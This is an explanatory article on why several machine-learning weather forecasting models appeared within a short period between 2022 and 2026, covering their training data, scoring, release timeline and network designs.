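# Why several machine-learning weather models arrived together: FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS

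## How weather is forecast, and what the learned models replace

Machine-learning weather models are neural networks that forecast the weather from patterns in past weather, whereas the older method solves the equations of physics. Several of the best appeared within a short period. In February 2022 the chip maker Nvidia released FourCastNet, the first such model to train on the standard archive of past weather at full detail. In November the Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu-Weather and reported that it beat the best physics-based forecast in the world, and on 24 December Google DeepMind reported much the same for GraphCast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental body that produces that physics-based forecast, was running its own learned model, AIFS, in real time by October 2023, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical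 weather prediction*. In protein structure prediction, by contrast, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had been well ahead of every other group's work. To explain the difference, we have to start with how forecasts are made, because the new models took over only one part of the process.

### From observations to products

Forecasting begins with measurements. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that around 800 million observations reach ECMWF each day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and become available to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellite instruments measure radiation, and ECMWF has to infer temperature or humidity from it. The measurements are also scattered in place and time, whereas a forecast needs a value for every point on a global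 grid at one moment.

Data assimilation fills that grid. ECMWF starts with a short forecast from its previous estimate of the atmosphere, then corrects it with new observations. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) gives the method. For a trial state of the atmosphere $x$, a set of formulas $H$ calculates the measurements the instruments should have returned. The misfit is $d = y^{o} - H(x)$, where $y^{o}$ is the real measurements (a further term allows for instrument bias). The procedure adjusts $x$ to reduce the misfit, weighing the estimated errors in the observations against those in the short forecast. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. $H$ includes a run of the physics-based model from the start of the time window to each observation, so the analysis already depends on that model before the new forecast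 begins.

The forecast model carries the analysis forward in time. In numerical weather prediction, it does this by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere step by step. ECMWF's version, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has grid points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. It advances nine minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps. Approximate formulas represent clouds, radiation and other processes too fine for the grid. ECMWF has long run the IFS both as a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and as an ensemble of about 50 forecasts, ENS.

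A global model produces a grid of numbers, but most users want something more specific, such as the temperature at an airport or the wind at a wind farm. Weather services produce these local forecasts with statistical corrections and with finer regional models that take the global forecast as input. Well-funded services do a good deal of this, but Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) note in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* that some services in West Africa and the Pacific rely on the raw global forecast alone.

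### The forecast model goes, the analysis stays

FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast replaced only the forecast model. Someone still had to collect the observations and turn them into an analysis, because these models need a complete state of the atmosphere to start from. Vaughan and colleagues consider the forecast model one of the easiest parts of the chain to replace with machine learning, and consider data assimilation, the step that produces the analysis, the hardest.

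In daily operation, the learned models depend on conventional data assimilation for their starting state. When ECMWF began running the companies' models live in early 2023, it started them from its own operational analysis. It starts its own learned ensemble the same way. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, ECMWF's guide for forecasters, explains that conventional assimilation produces a state on the 9 km grid, which the system converts to a coarser grid of about 25 km before the neural network runs.

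Researchers have since tried to do without the analysis. Vaughan and colleagues built Aardvark Weather, which produces local forecasts from raw observations, with no conventional analysis at run time. It used about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems and beat the American global model on many measures. But its grid was coarse, at 1.41 degrees, and its training still used past analyses. *Huracan* (2025), from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, presents a system that starts from observations alone and comes close to the accuracy of ECMWF's ensemble. Google's newest model, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues describe in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), combines two successive analyses with the twelve latest hourly satellite images. They add the images because the newest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours out of date, and a model that uses only analyses inherits their errors.

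Learned models are becoming less dependent on physics-based ones. But the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, October 2026) finds that the top-scoring learned models still rely heavily on physics-based models for training data and, in general, for initial conditions, the state from which a forecast starts. This reliance matters for the race of 2022 and 2023 because each team could take the hardest part of the forecasting chain ready-made from the same supplier.

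### ERA5

The training data also came from ECMWF, in the form of its ERA5 reanalysis. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather. A forecasting centre goes back through old observations and makes a new analysis for every hour, using the same system throughout. Hersbach, in *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940*, describes ERA5 as hourly global snapshots from 1940 to the present, at a resolution of about 31 km. The publicly available copy that most people use has grid points every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 28 km apart at the equator. It covers the upper air at 37 pressure levels. Meteorologists mark height by pressure, with 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) near the ground and 500 hPa roughly five and a half kilometres up.

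ERA5 is good training material for a neural network because it is complete, consistent and large. Weather stations and balloons are scarce over oceans, deserts and the polar regions, and the satellites that cover those places do not measure temperature or humidity directly. ERA5 still has a value for each quantity at every point for every hour, because data assimilation blends all these observations with the physics-based model. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *Global reanalysis*, call such products "maps without gaps". ECMWF upgrades its live forecasting system about once or twice a year, so an archive of its old live analyses would mix changes in the weather with changes in the software. For ERA5 it used the 2016 version throughout. The years 1979 to 2017, which Huawei used for training, hold about 340,000 hourly states.

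ERA5's consistency is limited because, although its software stayed the same, the number of observations it used rose from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to around 24 million a day by the end of 2018. It used no satellite data before 1970, which is one reason to start training in 1979, as most teams did.

ERA5 is also a model product, and it can contain errors that a network trained on it will copy. Rainfall and extreme winds are known weak spots. When the storm Egon reached the French coast in January 2017, instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 metres per second, but ERA5 has 32.7. Its successor, ERA6, which is now in production, has 38.7, as Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*. ECMWF does not expect to publish the first years of ERA6 data until towards the end of 2027.

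Tests that start a learned model from ERA5 give it a small advantage it would not have in a live forecast. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *WeatherBench 2* that ERA5's state for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a live analysis can use observations from no more than three hours later. For GraphCast, this made a difference of up to 5% in the error.

### One training example

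In one training example, the input is the ERA5 state of the whole atmosphere at midnight UTC on 10 March 2005, and the target is the ERA5 state six hours later.

A global grid with points every 0.25 degrees has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, or 1,038,240 points. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which describes Huawei's model, uses five quantities at each point on each of 13 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and geopotential, which expresses how high the pressure level lies. It adds four surface quantities, for a total of 69 numbers per point and about 72 million for the whole globe. Thirteen levels became the usual choice, compared with 137 in the IFS, but *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used all 37 of the public levels. It also gave the network two input states, the current one and the one from six hours before.

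The network turns the input into a guess at the target. In most of these models the guess takes the form of a change to add to the present state:

$$\hat{x}_{t+6\mathrm{h}} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-6\mathrm{h}})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, the hat marks a prediction, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ is its set of adjustable parameters, of which GraphCast has 36.7 million. (A model with a single input state drops the second term in the bracket.) The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 state for 06:00, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all to reduce it. It then repeats the process with another pair of states. No equation of motion enters at any point. The network learns anything it captures about how a storm moves or how cold air sinks by reducing the error on pairs like this one.

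### Ten days in forty steps

A network trained this way forecasts six hours ahead, but the medium range, which matters most here, runs from about 3 to 15 days. To forecast that far, the forecaster feeds the output back in, so the prediction for 06:00 becomes the input for the noon prediction, and so on. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network. ECMWF runs its learned ensemble for 60 passes, to reach day 15.

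These models are fast partly because they take six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 steps where the IFS needs 1,600. A conventional physics-based model with a 30 km grid could not take steps that long, because the calculation would become unstable. A learned model finishes a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on a single graphics processor, while the IFS takes about half an hour on around 50 nodes of a supercomputer. ECMWF attributes the learned model's speed partly to the long step and the small number of levels and variables.

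Errors in each pass feed into the next. After the first pass, the network works from its own slightly wrong output, which is unlike anything in its training if it was trained only on single steps. Bi and colleagues blamed this for much of FourCastNet's inaccuracy, since a seven-day forecast took 28 passes and no physical law constrained the result. They trained a separate network for 24-hour steps, so that a ten-day forecast takes only ten passes. Lam and colleagues kept the six-hour step but fed the network's output back in during training, scoring it on chains of up to 12 steps. That improved the later days of the forecast but also blurred them.

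### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean square error, or RMSE. Researchers compute it separately for each variable, each level and each forecast range (how far ahead the forecast looks). In the form that Rasp and colleagues use it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T\,I\,J}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w(i)\,\bigl(f_{t,i,j}-o_{t,i,j}\bigr)^2}$$

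where $f$ is the forecast and $o$ the true value, at time $t$, latitude row $i$ and longitude column $j$. The weight $w(i)$ makes up for the fact that grid cells shrink towards the poles. Lower is better. Because of the squaring, big misses count for more than their share: errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees average 2 degrees, but their RMSE is about 2.4.

The most common measure is the error in forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead. Bi and colleagues reported an RMSE of 333.7 for the IFS and 296.7 for Pangu-Weather. Dividing by the strength of gravity converts these to errors in the height of the 500 hPa level of about 34 metres for the IFS and 30 metres for Pangu-Weather, whose error was 11% smaller.

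RMSE is biased towards vague forecasts. A forecast that puts a storm of the right strength 200 km from where it occurs is penalised at both places, while a forecast with no storm is penalised only where the storm occurs. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore tends to produce smooth fields when the outcome is uncertain. In 2023 there was real suspicion that the learned models scored well because of this smoothing and ERA5's late observations. ECMWF checked with live forecasts and concluded that both effects helped, but that a significant improvement remained without them.

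Smoothing also hides the chance of bad weather, which is what many users most need to know. Forecasters estimate that chance with an ensemble. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the initial conditions can lead to a completely different week of weather. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles explains that the centre runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points, with slight variations in the model, and uses their spread to estimate the uncertainty. If 35 out of 50 forecasts put the temperature above some threshold, the forecast probability is 70%. The ensemble is reliable if the temperature exceeds the threshold on about 70% of the occasions when it gives that probability. Ensembles are scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is also better when lower.

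### Publication lag and skill gap

Research teams can be close in time or in forecast accuracy. Publication lag is the time between one team's first public result and a rival's result on the same task, whatever the rival's score. Skill gap is the difference in forecast accuracy between two models at the same date. Publication lag ignores the score so that the two measures stay separate.

The publication lag between two models can be a poor guide to the gap in their skill, as a hypothetical example shows. Team A publishes a global model in January with a five-day error of 30 metres. Team B publishes one for the same task in March, only two months later, but its error is 45 metres. That is 50% larger, so few forecasters would choose B's model. Team C publishes two years after A, and its model has an error of 31 metres. If A has not improved its model in the meantime, the skill gap between A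 and C is only one metre despite the much longer lag.

Both measures need care when applied to real teams. A company may hold a result back for months before publishing, so the lag between papers can differ from the lag between laboratories. The lag also depends on how narrowly the task is defined. One week before FourCastNet, Ryan Keisler, an unaffiliated researcher, published a learned global model with a one-degree grid. If the task is global forecasting, Keisler came first by a week. On the 0.25-degree grid, Nvidia had no rival until Huawei's paper nine months later. By then the skill gap was wide. On the five-day measure above, Bi and colleagues put the error of a single FourCastNet forecast at 484.5, or about 49 metres, against 30 metres for their own model.

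## The order of arrival, 2018 to 2026

The lag between two teams depends on which date counts as a model's arrival. GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, first appeared in December 2023 as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. The journal *Nature* published the paper on 4 December 2024, as *Google says its new AI model beats traditional weather forecasting* (2024) reported that day. ECMWF released its first learned ensemble in June 2024, about six months after GenCast's preprint but before its journal publication.

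The preprint date is the better guide, because rivals can learn from a preprint and try to beat its results as soon as it goes online. For AIFS, the launch date is a better guide than the paper's, because ECMWF showed the system's forecasts to the public in October 2023, eight months before it published *AIFS* (2024), the paper that describes it. The fairest date for each model is therefore when its first public version appeared, whether as a paper or a live forecast.

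### Slow years, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models based on machine learning*. ECMWF regards it as the first paper that aimed to replace the whole medium-range forecast model with a neural network trained on reanalysis. According to Chantry (2023), in *AI models at ECMWF*, they used ERA5 at a resolution of about 500 km and predicted 500 hPa geopotential.

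In 2020 Rasp and colleagues, with help from ECMWF, published WeatherBench, a common test for such models. It fixed the data, the split between training and test years, the main quantities to predict and the scores, so anyone could train a model and compare it with everyone else's. But most of the models were so coarse that a hurricane hardly showed up. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) put the usual grid at 5.625 degrees, which is 2,048 points for the whole globe. The public ERA5 grid has about 500 times as many.

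Weather centres mostly used machine learning to speed up or correct parts of their physics-based models. According to ECMWF, they treated full replacement as a "scientific playground" for new network designs. So the question had been public for almost four years, and the common test for about two, before anyone produced a competitive model.

### Ten months in 2022

*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) was the first to do so, in mid-February. Keisler reported accuracy comparable to that of the American and European physics-based models, with the caveats that the comparison was made at 1-degree resolution and that the learned model started from reanalysis.

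FourCastNet followed a week later, in a paper dated 24 February. Its finer grid allowed the first direct comparison between a learned model and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Pathak and colleagues found FourCastNet about as accurate as the IFS for up to three days and less accurate for the rest of the week. In August the Nvidia team published a follow-up about training the model on 3,072 graphics processors. That paper, *FourCastNet* (Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), still described the model's accuracy only as "approaching" the state of the art.

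In November, Bi and colleagues at Huawei made the stronger claim that Pangu-Weather was the first AI method to beat the best physics-based forecasts on every quantity, from one hour to one week ahead, and that it "ends the debate" over whether such a method could. Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more cautious in the GraphCast preprint of 24 December, crediting Pangu-Weather with beating HRES on many of the nine variables and levels that Huawei had presented. They reported that GraphCast beat HRES on 90.0% of 2,760 combinations of variable, level and forecast range, and beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Huawei had published.

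### From papers to daily services

Several more models appeared in the first half of 2023. Microsoft published ClimaX in January, which could forecast at several resolutions and for single regions as well as the globe. In April a group of Chinese academics and the Shanghai weather bureau published FengWu, which Chantry lists as improving on GraphCast at longer ranges. By the end of June Alibaba had published SwinRDM, Nvidia had published a successor to FourCastNet, and another Chinese team had published FuXi, which forecasts 15 days ahead.

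ECMWF launched AIFS on 13 October 2023. This first version, which ECMWF (2023) described as an alpha, had a 1-degree grid and did not yet predict rain. A version on a 0.25-degree grid followed on 10 January 2024 (ECMWF, *European met services pool resources to intensify use of AI*, 2024), and the first ensemble version on 21 June. On 25 February 2025, AIFS became operational, meaning part of ECMWF's regular service to forecasters. ECMWF (2025) claimed gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. The operational ensemble, with 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025).

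In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, put its own learned global models into operation. On 26 January 2026 Nvidia released Earth-2, a family of models that Pritchard described in *NVIDIA Launches Earth-2 Family of Open Models* as the first fully open set of AI weather tools. Nvidia claimed that the family's medium-range model beat the leading open models on the most common variables. Openness distinguished Earth-2 from Google's best model, WeatherNext 2, whose code and weights (the trained parameters) Google had not yet released. ECMWF upgraded its ensemble to AIFS ENS v2 on 12 May. Google launched WeatherNext 3 on 31 August, according to its *Release notes* (2026), and announced it three days later.

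By then the first-generation models were being retired. ECMWF had run FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's later model Aurora alongside its own models, and it stopped running all four with the May upgrade (ECMWF, 2026). In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) attribute the decision to the external models' poorer performance after ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which supplies their starting state. The first version of AIFS ENS also got worse when it started from the new IFS, but ECMWF could retrain it. In July Google withdrew its GraphCast and GenCast forecast data in favour of newer models.

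The table gives the dates for the main models. Journal and conference years come from the reference lists of *Physics-Assisted and Topology-Informed Deep Learning for Weather Prediction* (2025) and *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023), and the GenCast figure comes from Gizmodo's *Europe’s new AI weather model is faster, smarter and free*. A dash means there is no such date, or no firm one.

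| Organisation | Model | First public version | Journal or conference | Live operation | What its makers claimed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Keisler | Unnamed | Mid-February 2022 | — | — | Earlier learned models |
| Nvidia | FourCastNet | 24 February 2022 | PASC conference, 2023 | 2023, at ECMWF | IFS on rain and other small-scale variables, at short range |
| Huawei | Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | *Nature*, 2023 | 2023, at ECMWF | IFS on all variables, up to one week |
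| Google DeepMind | GraphCast | 24 December 2022 | *Science*, 2023 | 2023, at ECMWF | HRES on 90.0% of targets; Pangu-Weather on 99.2% |
| Chinese academics and Shanghai weather bureau | FengWu | April 2023 | — | — | GraphCast at longer ranges |
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | 13 October 2023 | — | Experimental 13 October 2023; operational 25 February 2025 | Physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% |
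| Google DeepMind | GenCast | December 2023 | *Nature*, 4 December 2024 | — | ENS on 97.2% of targets |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | 21 June 2024 | — | Operational 1 July 2025; v2 on 12 May 2026 | Ensembles built with GenCast's method (diffusion) |
| Nvidia | Earth-2 Medium Range | 26 January 2026 | — | January 2026, at the forecasting company Brightband | Leading open models |
| Google | WeatherNext 3 | 31 August 2026 | — | 31 August 2026 | All other global models |

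These are the developers' own claims, and each team chose its own targets. The last claim has some outside support, since Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) bases it on live scores that Brightband computes.

### The lags

Each task has its own publication lag.

| Task | First | Next | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive global forecast on any grid | Keisler | FourCastNet | 1 week |
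| Global forecast on the 0.25-degree grid | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather | About 9 months |
| Single forecast said to beat ECMWF's best | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Less than 8 weeks |
| Learned ensemble to rival ECMWF's | GenCast | AIFS, first ensemble version | About 6 months |
| Operational learned model at a public weather service | ECMWF | NOAA | About 10 months |

Each of these lags is shorter than a year. The third is the most significant, because the field's main goal had been to beat ECMWF's best forecast, and a second team claimed to have done so less than eight weeks after Huawei. FengWu's team became the third about five months after Pangu-Weather appeared, and ECMWF was running its own learned model about eleven months after Pangu-Weather.

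The measure becomes less useful after 2025, because several organisations now have a working global model and release new versions of it, leaving fewer first results to count from. Releases have still come steadily. In 2026 Nvidia, ECMWF and Google each brought out a major one, at intervals of about 15 and 16 weeks.

### Who built on whom

Two teams can arrive close together because both were ready at the same time, in which case the means to solve the problem must already have been widely available. They can also arrive close together because the first team published its method and the second learned from it. The papers' citations and the teams' own accounts help to tell these cases apart.

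Keisler's and Nvidia's models appeared a week apart, too little time for either to have designed and trained a global model in response to the other. The FourCastNet preprint also seems to overlook Keisler's model. Pathak and colleagues wrote that FourCastNet had eight times the resolution of the best earlier learned models, which is right for the 2-degree models of 2020, but Keisler's 1-degree grid was only four times as coarse as theirs.

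Pangu-Weather and GraphCast also look nearly independent of each other. Lam and colleagues had clearly read Huawei's preprint, because they scored GraphCast on Huawei's published targets. They could have added that comparison in eight weeks, but they could hardly have built a model of quite different design in that time. Even with all the earlier papers to hand, ECMWF needed at least a few months to build the first AIFS, which was a coarser model.

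Both teams had earlier work to build on. Nvidia's paper had come out about nine months before Huawei's, and Huawei treated FourCastNet as the model to beat. Lam and colleagues describe Keisler's design, published ten months before theirs, as the closest to their own. But Keisler had drawn on earlier work on graph neural networks by Peter Battaglia, who also worked on GraphCast, so the similarity may come more from this shared source than from GraphCast following Keisler. All of these teams worked on a problem that ECMWF had set out in 2018, using data that ECMWF had produced.

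AIFS clearly built on earlier models. Chantry described it in his slides as "particularly inspired by Keisler & GraphCast", and ECMWF said in later slides (2025) that the first version followed those two papers. In its launch notice, ECMWF said it had also considered the published designs of FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, FengWu and FuXi before choosing graph networks.

Some later groups had even less work to do because they could start from a finished model. Canadian researchers adapted GraphCast to Canadian analyses in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024), and the paper cites a NOAA version of GraphCast that starts from American data. NOAA was therefore working with Google DeepMind's model more than a year before its own model became operational.

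Later, other developers also borrowed from ECMWF. ECMWF trained its operational ensemble directly on the CRPS, the usual ensemble score. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, it states that Nvidia adopted this approach for FourCastNet 3, and Google DeepMind for the design behind WeatherNext 2. ECMWF is describing its own influence, so the claim deserves some caution. If the claim is right, ECMWF had come late to single forecasts but was supplying methods to the early leaders within about two years.

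### Start dates, unpublished work and early versions

Publication dates do not show when a project began, and ECMWF's accounts of when work on AIFS started differ. Clare (2026) writes in *Data-driven weather forecasting* that prototype work began in early 2023. Lang and Chantry (2024) write in *Enter the ensembles* that ECMWF set about creating the system that summer, and the October launch notice described AIFS as "barely a few months old". ECMWF caught up in three or four months if work began in the summer, but may have taken nine if it began early in the year. That is a big difference when estimating how fast a follower can move. The companies' start dates are even harder to establish. Lam and colleagues cite work on learned simulators going back to 2016, including several of their own papers, but that does not date the start of GraphCast.

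The dates also don't show what teams had built but not released, or what they tried and abandoned. GraphCast's public code repository dates from 14 July 2023, almost seven months after the preprint, so outsiders could read about the model before they could run it. Google's release notes date WeatherNext 2 to June 2025, but Google released the code and weights only on 6 August 2026, together with those of its cyclone model. The cyclone model had already helped American forecasters through the 2025 hurricane season, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

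Finally, the first version of a model may have a much coarser grid than the rival it seems to match. GenCast had a 1-degree grid in December 2023 and a 0.25-degree grid by the time it appeared in *Nature*. ECMWF's first learned ensemble, which followed the first version of GenCast by six months, also had a 1-degree grid, so the two are comparable in resolution. AIFS launched less than ten months after GraphCast, but its grid was four times as coarse. It reached GraphCast's resolution in January 2024, more than a year after GraphCast appeared.

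## How FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS work

The networks in these models differ a good deal, so the short lags between them can't be explained by each team copying the only design that worked. They differ most in how they carry information from one part of the map to another. Every model needs some way to do this, because the weather at a place six hours from now depends on conditions hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Comparing each point on the 0.25-degree grid with every other point would take about a trillion comparisons, which is far too many.

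All five models work in three stages. An encoder condenses the grid into a smaller set of points and gives each point a list of numbers, called features, which the model learns to compute during training. A processor passes information between these points, and a decoder turns the features back into weather on the original grid. The models differ most in the processor. Keisler's model and GraphCast pass messages along the links of a graph, FourCastNet breaks the features into waves and processes those, and Pangu-Weather compares blocks of air within small windows. AIFS combines parts of the graph and window designs.

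### Keisler's graph network

A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. The model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* starts from a one-degree grid of 65,160 points. Each point has 78 weather values: temperature, humidity, geopotential and three components of the wind, each at 13 pressure levels. The network also receives values that don't need to be forecast, such as the height of the land, the time of year and the strength of the sunlight.

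The encoder gathers the values from nearby grid points into 5,882 nodes, each with 256 features. The nodes are spread almost evenly over the globe, about 330 km apart, on a mesh based on the icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. On a latitude-longitude grid, points crowd together towards the poles, where the extra computing brings little benefit.

The processor then runs nine rounds of message passing. In each round a small neural network computes a message for every edge, and a second small network updates every node from the messages that reach it. GraphCast works in the same way, and Lam and colleagues write out the rule, which in simplified notation is

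$$e'_{s\to r} = \phi\,(e_{s\to r},\, v_s,\, v_r), \qquad v'_r = v_r + \psi\Bigl(v_r,\, \sum_{s} e'_{s\to r}\Bigr)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_r$ are the features of the sending and receiving nodes, $e_{s\to r}$ describes the edge between them (initially its length and direction), and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the two small networks. Within a round, the model uses the same $\phi$ and $\psi$ everywhere on the globe, so what it learns about air over the Pacific also applies over the Atlantic. In Keisler's model a node exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbours, so nine rounds carry information roughly 3,000 km. That is farther than even a very strong jet stream would carry air in six hours.

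The decoder passes the result from the mesh back to the grid as a six-hour change in each of the 78 values, and the model adds this change to the starting state.

Keisler did not run controlled tests of which design choices mattered, but judged from many small experiments that the model probably improved on earlier learned models partly because it was more detailed. Each step predicts about five million numbers, 50 to 2,000 times as many as in the best models before it. Another likely reason was that, in training, Keisler divided the error in each quantity by the amount that quantity typically changes in three hours, which worked much better than dividing by its overall variability. Beyond about six days, hexagonal patterns began to appear in the forecasts, apparently because of the mesh.

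### GraphCast's mesh at several scales

GraphCast uses the same three stages, but on a grid with 16 times as many points. Each of the 1,038,240 grid points has 474 input values. Of these, 454 describe the weather at two times six hours apart, and the rest describe sunlight, time and location. Lam and colleagues found in early experiments that using weather from two times worked better than using one, and that adding a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory.

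With the finer grid, information needs more steps to cover the same distance. GraphCast's mesh also starts as an icosahedron, with 12 corners. Each triangular face is split into four smaller triangles, the new corners are pushed out to the surface of the sphere, and the process is repeated six times. This produces 40,962 nodes about 110 km apart. If messages could pass only between neighbours at that spacing, they would travel less than 2,000 km in the processor's 16 rounds.

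Lam and colleagues solved this by keeping the edges from every stage of the splitting. The 12 original corners remain nodes in the finished mesh, joined by edges about 7,000 km long. Each later stage adds edges about half as long as those from the stage before. A message can therefore cross an ocean in one round along a long edge and then spread locally along short ones. The longer edges add little computation, because the finest mesh alone has 245,760 edges, counting each direction separately, and all the stages together have 327,660, a third more.

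In the encoder, each mesh node receives information from nearby grid points. In the decoder, each grid point receives information from the three mesh nodes at the corners of the triangle that contains it. As in Keisler's model, the output is a change to add to the latest state.

### FourCastNet's waves

Pathak and colleagues treated the weather map as an image and started from the vision transformer, a type of network that other researchers had developed for recognising pictures. It cuts an image into small squares, or patches, then uses a mechanism called attention to compare every patch with every other and update each one with information from the relevant ones. FourCastNet cuts its grid of 720 by 1,440 points into patches of 8 by 8, giving 16,200 patches with 768 features each. Full attention would need about 262 million comparisons in every layer.

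FourCastNet replaces attention with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. If $X$ is the grid of patches, each layer computes

$$Z = \mathrm{DFT}(X), \qquad \tilde{Z} = S_\lambda\bigl(\mathrm{MLP}(Z)\bigr), \qquad Y = \mathrm{IDFT}(\tilde{Z}) + X$$

The first operation turns the patches into waves. In the second, a small neural network (the MLP) adjusts the waves, and the function $S_\lambda$ then shrinks every value towards zero by $\lambda = 0.01$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero, so 0.05 becomes 0.04 and 0.005 becomes 0. The third operation turns the waves back into patches and adds the original input. Each wave spans the whole map, so changing one wave affects every patch, and a single layer can connect any two places on Earth. The computation grows as $N \log N$ for $N$ patches instead of $N^2$. For 16,200 patches,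 that is roughly 230,000 compared with 262 million, ignoring constant factors.

After this, another small network mixes the features within each patch. FourCastNet has twelve such layers, and a final step converts the features back into a map of the weather six hours later. A separate network estimates rainfall from the forecast. Pathak and colleagues predicted rain separately because it is zero in most places and very large in a few, which makes it hard to learn alongside smoother quantities like pressure.

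FourCastNet predicts only 20 quantities and takes its upper-air data from four pressure levels. It treats the globe as a flat rectangle. A Fourier transform of a rectangle assumes that opposite edges join up, but on a globe only the east and west edges do, since the other two are the poles. Some later designs use waves that fit a sphere. According to the review *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, one of them significantly improved forecasts for the lower and middle troposphere (the layer of air nearest the ground) up to seven days ahead.

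### Pangu-Weather's blocks and windows

Pangu-Weather also began with a transformer from image recognition, but it treats height as a third dimension alongside latitude and longitude. Earlier models treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat images, with height as just another item in the list of values at each point. Bi and colleagues thought this was a mistake because many weather processes, such as rising warm air, happen in three dimensions.

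Pangu-Weather's encoder cuts the upper air into blocks that each span two pressure levels and four by four grid points. The 13 levels, with some padding, make seven layers of blocks, and the surface makes an eighth. Each layer has 360 by 181 blocks, so there are 521,280 in total, and each block is represented by 192 features.

Attention between all pairs of blocks would need about 270 billion comparisons per layer. Pangu-Weather instead divides the atmosphere into windows of at most 144 blocks, two high, 12 wide and six deep, and each block compares itself only with the others in its window. That cuts the number to about 75 million. Within a window the calculation is

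$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{SoftMax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + B\right)V$$

For each block, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Multiplying one block's query by another block's key gives a score for how relevant the second block is to the first. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of each list, keeps them in a workable range. The SoftMax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the first block receives the weighted average of the other blocks' values.

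Fixed windows would separate adjacent blocks on either side of a boundary, so the windows move by half their width in every layer, and blocks separated in one layer share a window in the next. The windows wrap around from the eastern edge of the map to the western edge. After two layers, the network merges each group of four neighbouring blocks into one, so a window with the same number of blocks covers four times the area. It keeps this coarser arrangement for twelve layers, then returns to the finer one for the last two.

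The term $B$ adapts the network to the Earth. Pangu-Weather learns a separate set of values of $B$ for each band of latitude and height, because blocks near the poles cover less ground and because wind and temperature vary systematically with latitude and height. In the original image network, $B$ depends only on how far apart two patches are, since an object looks the same anywhere in a photograph. Pangu-Weather therefore has 527 times as many of these values as the original design would have. Bi and colleagues report that the change made training converge faster.

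### Reaching 56 hours in five steps

To limit the build-up of errors over many passes, Huawei trained four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Each pass uses the longest step that fits in the remaining time, so the 24-hour network covers most of a long forecast and the shorter ones cover the remainder.

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the journal version of the Pangu-Weather paper, give a 56-hour forecast as an example. Two 24-hour steps reach 48 hours and leave eight. One 6-hour step leaves two, which is too short for the 3-hour network, so two 1-hour steps finish the forecast:

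$$56 = 24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1$$

That takes five passes, compared with 56 using only the 1-hour network. Taking the longest step first gives the fewest steps here because each step length divides evenly into the next, though it doesn't for every set of step lengths. Three 1-hour steps can be replaced by one 3-hour step, two 3-hour steps by one 6-hour step, and four 6-hour steps by one 24-hour step. The rule produces the only plan in which no such replacement is possible.

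With this method, a 72-hour forecast takes three passes, while a 71-hour forecast takes eight (24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1). The 71-hour forecast is clearly less accurate than the 72-hour forecast for some quantities, including humidity and surface temperature. Forecasts for neighbouring hours can also be inconsistent, since they come from different combinations of networks. Bi and colleagues did not train a network for steps longer than 24 hours, because longer steps are much harder to learn.

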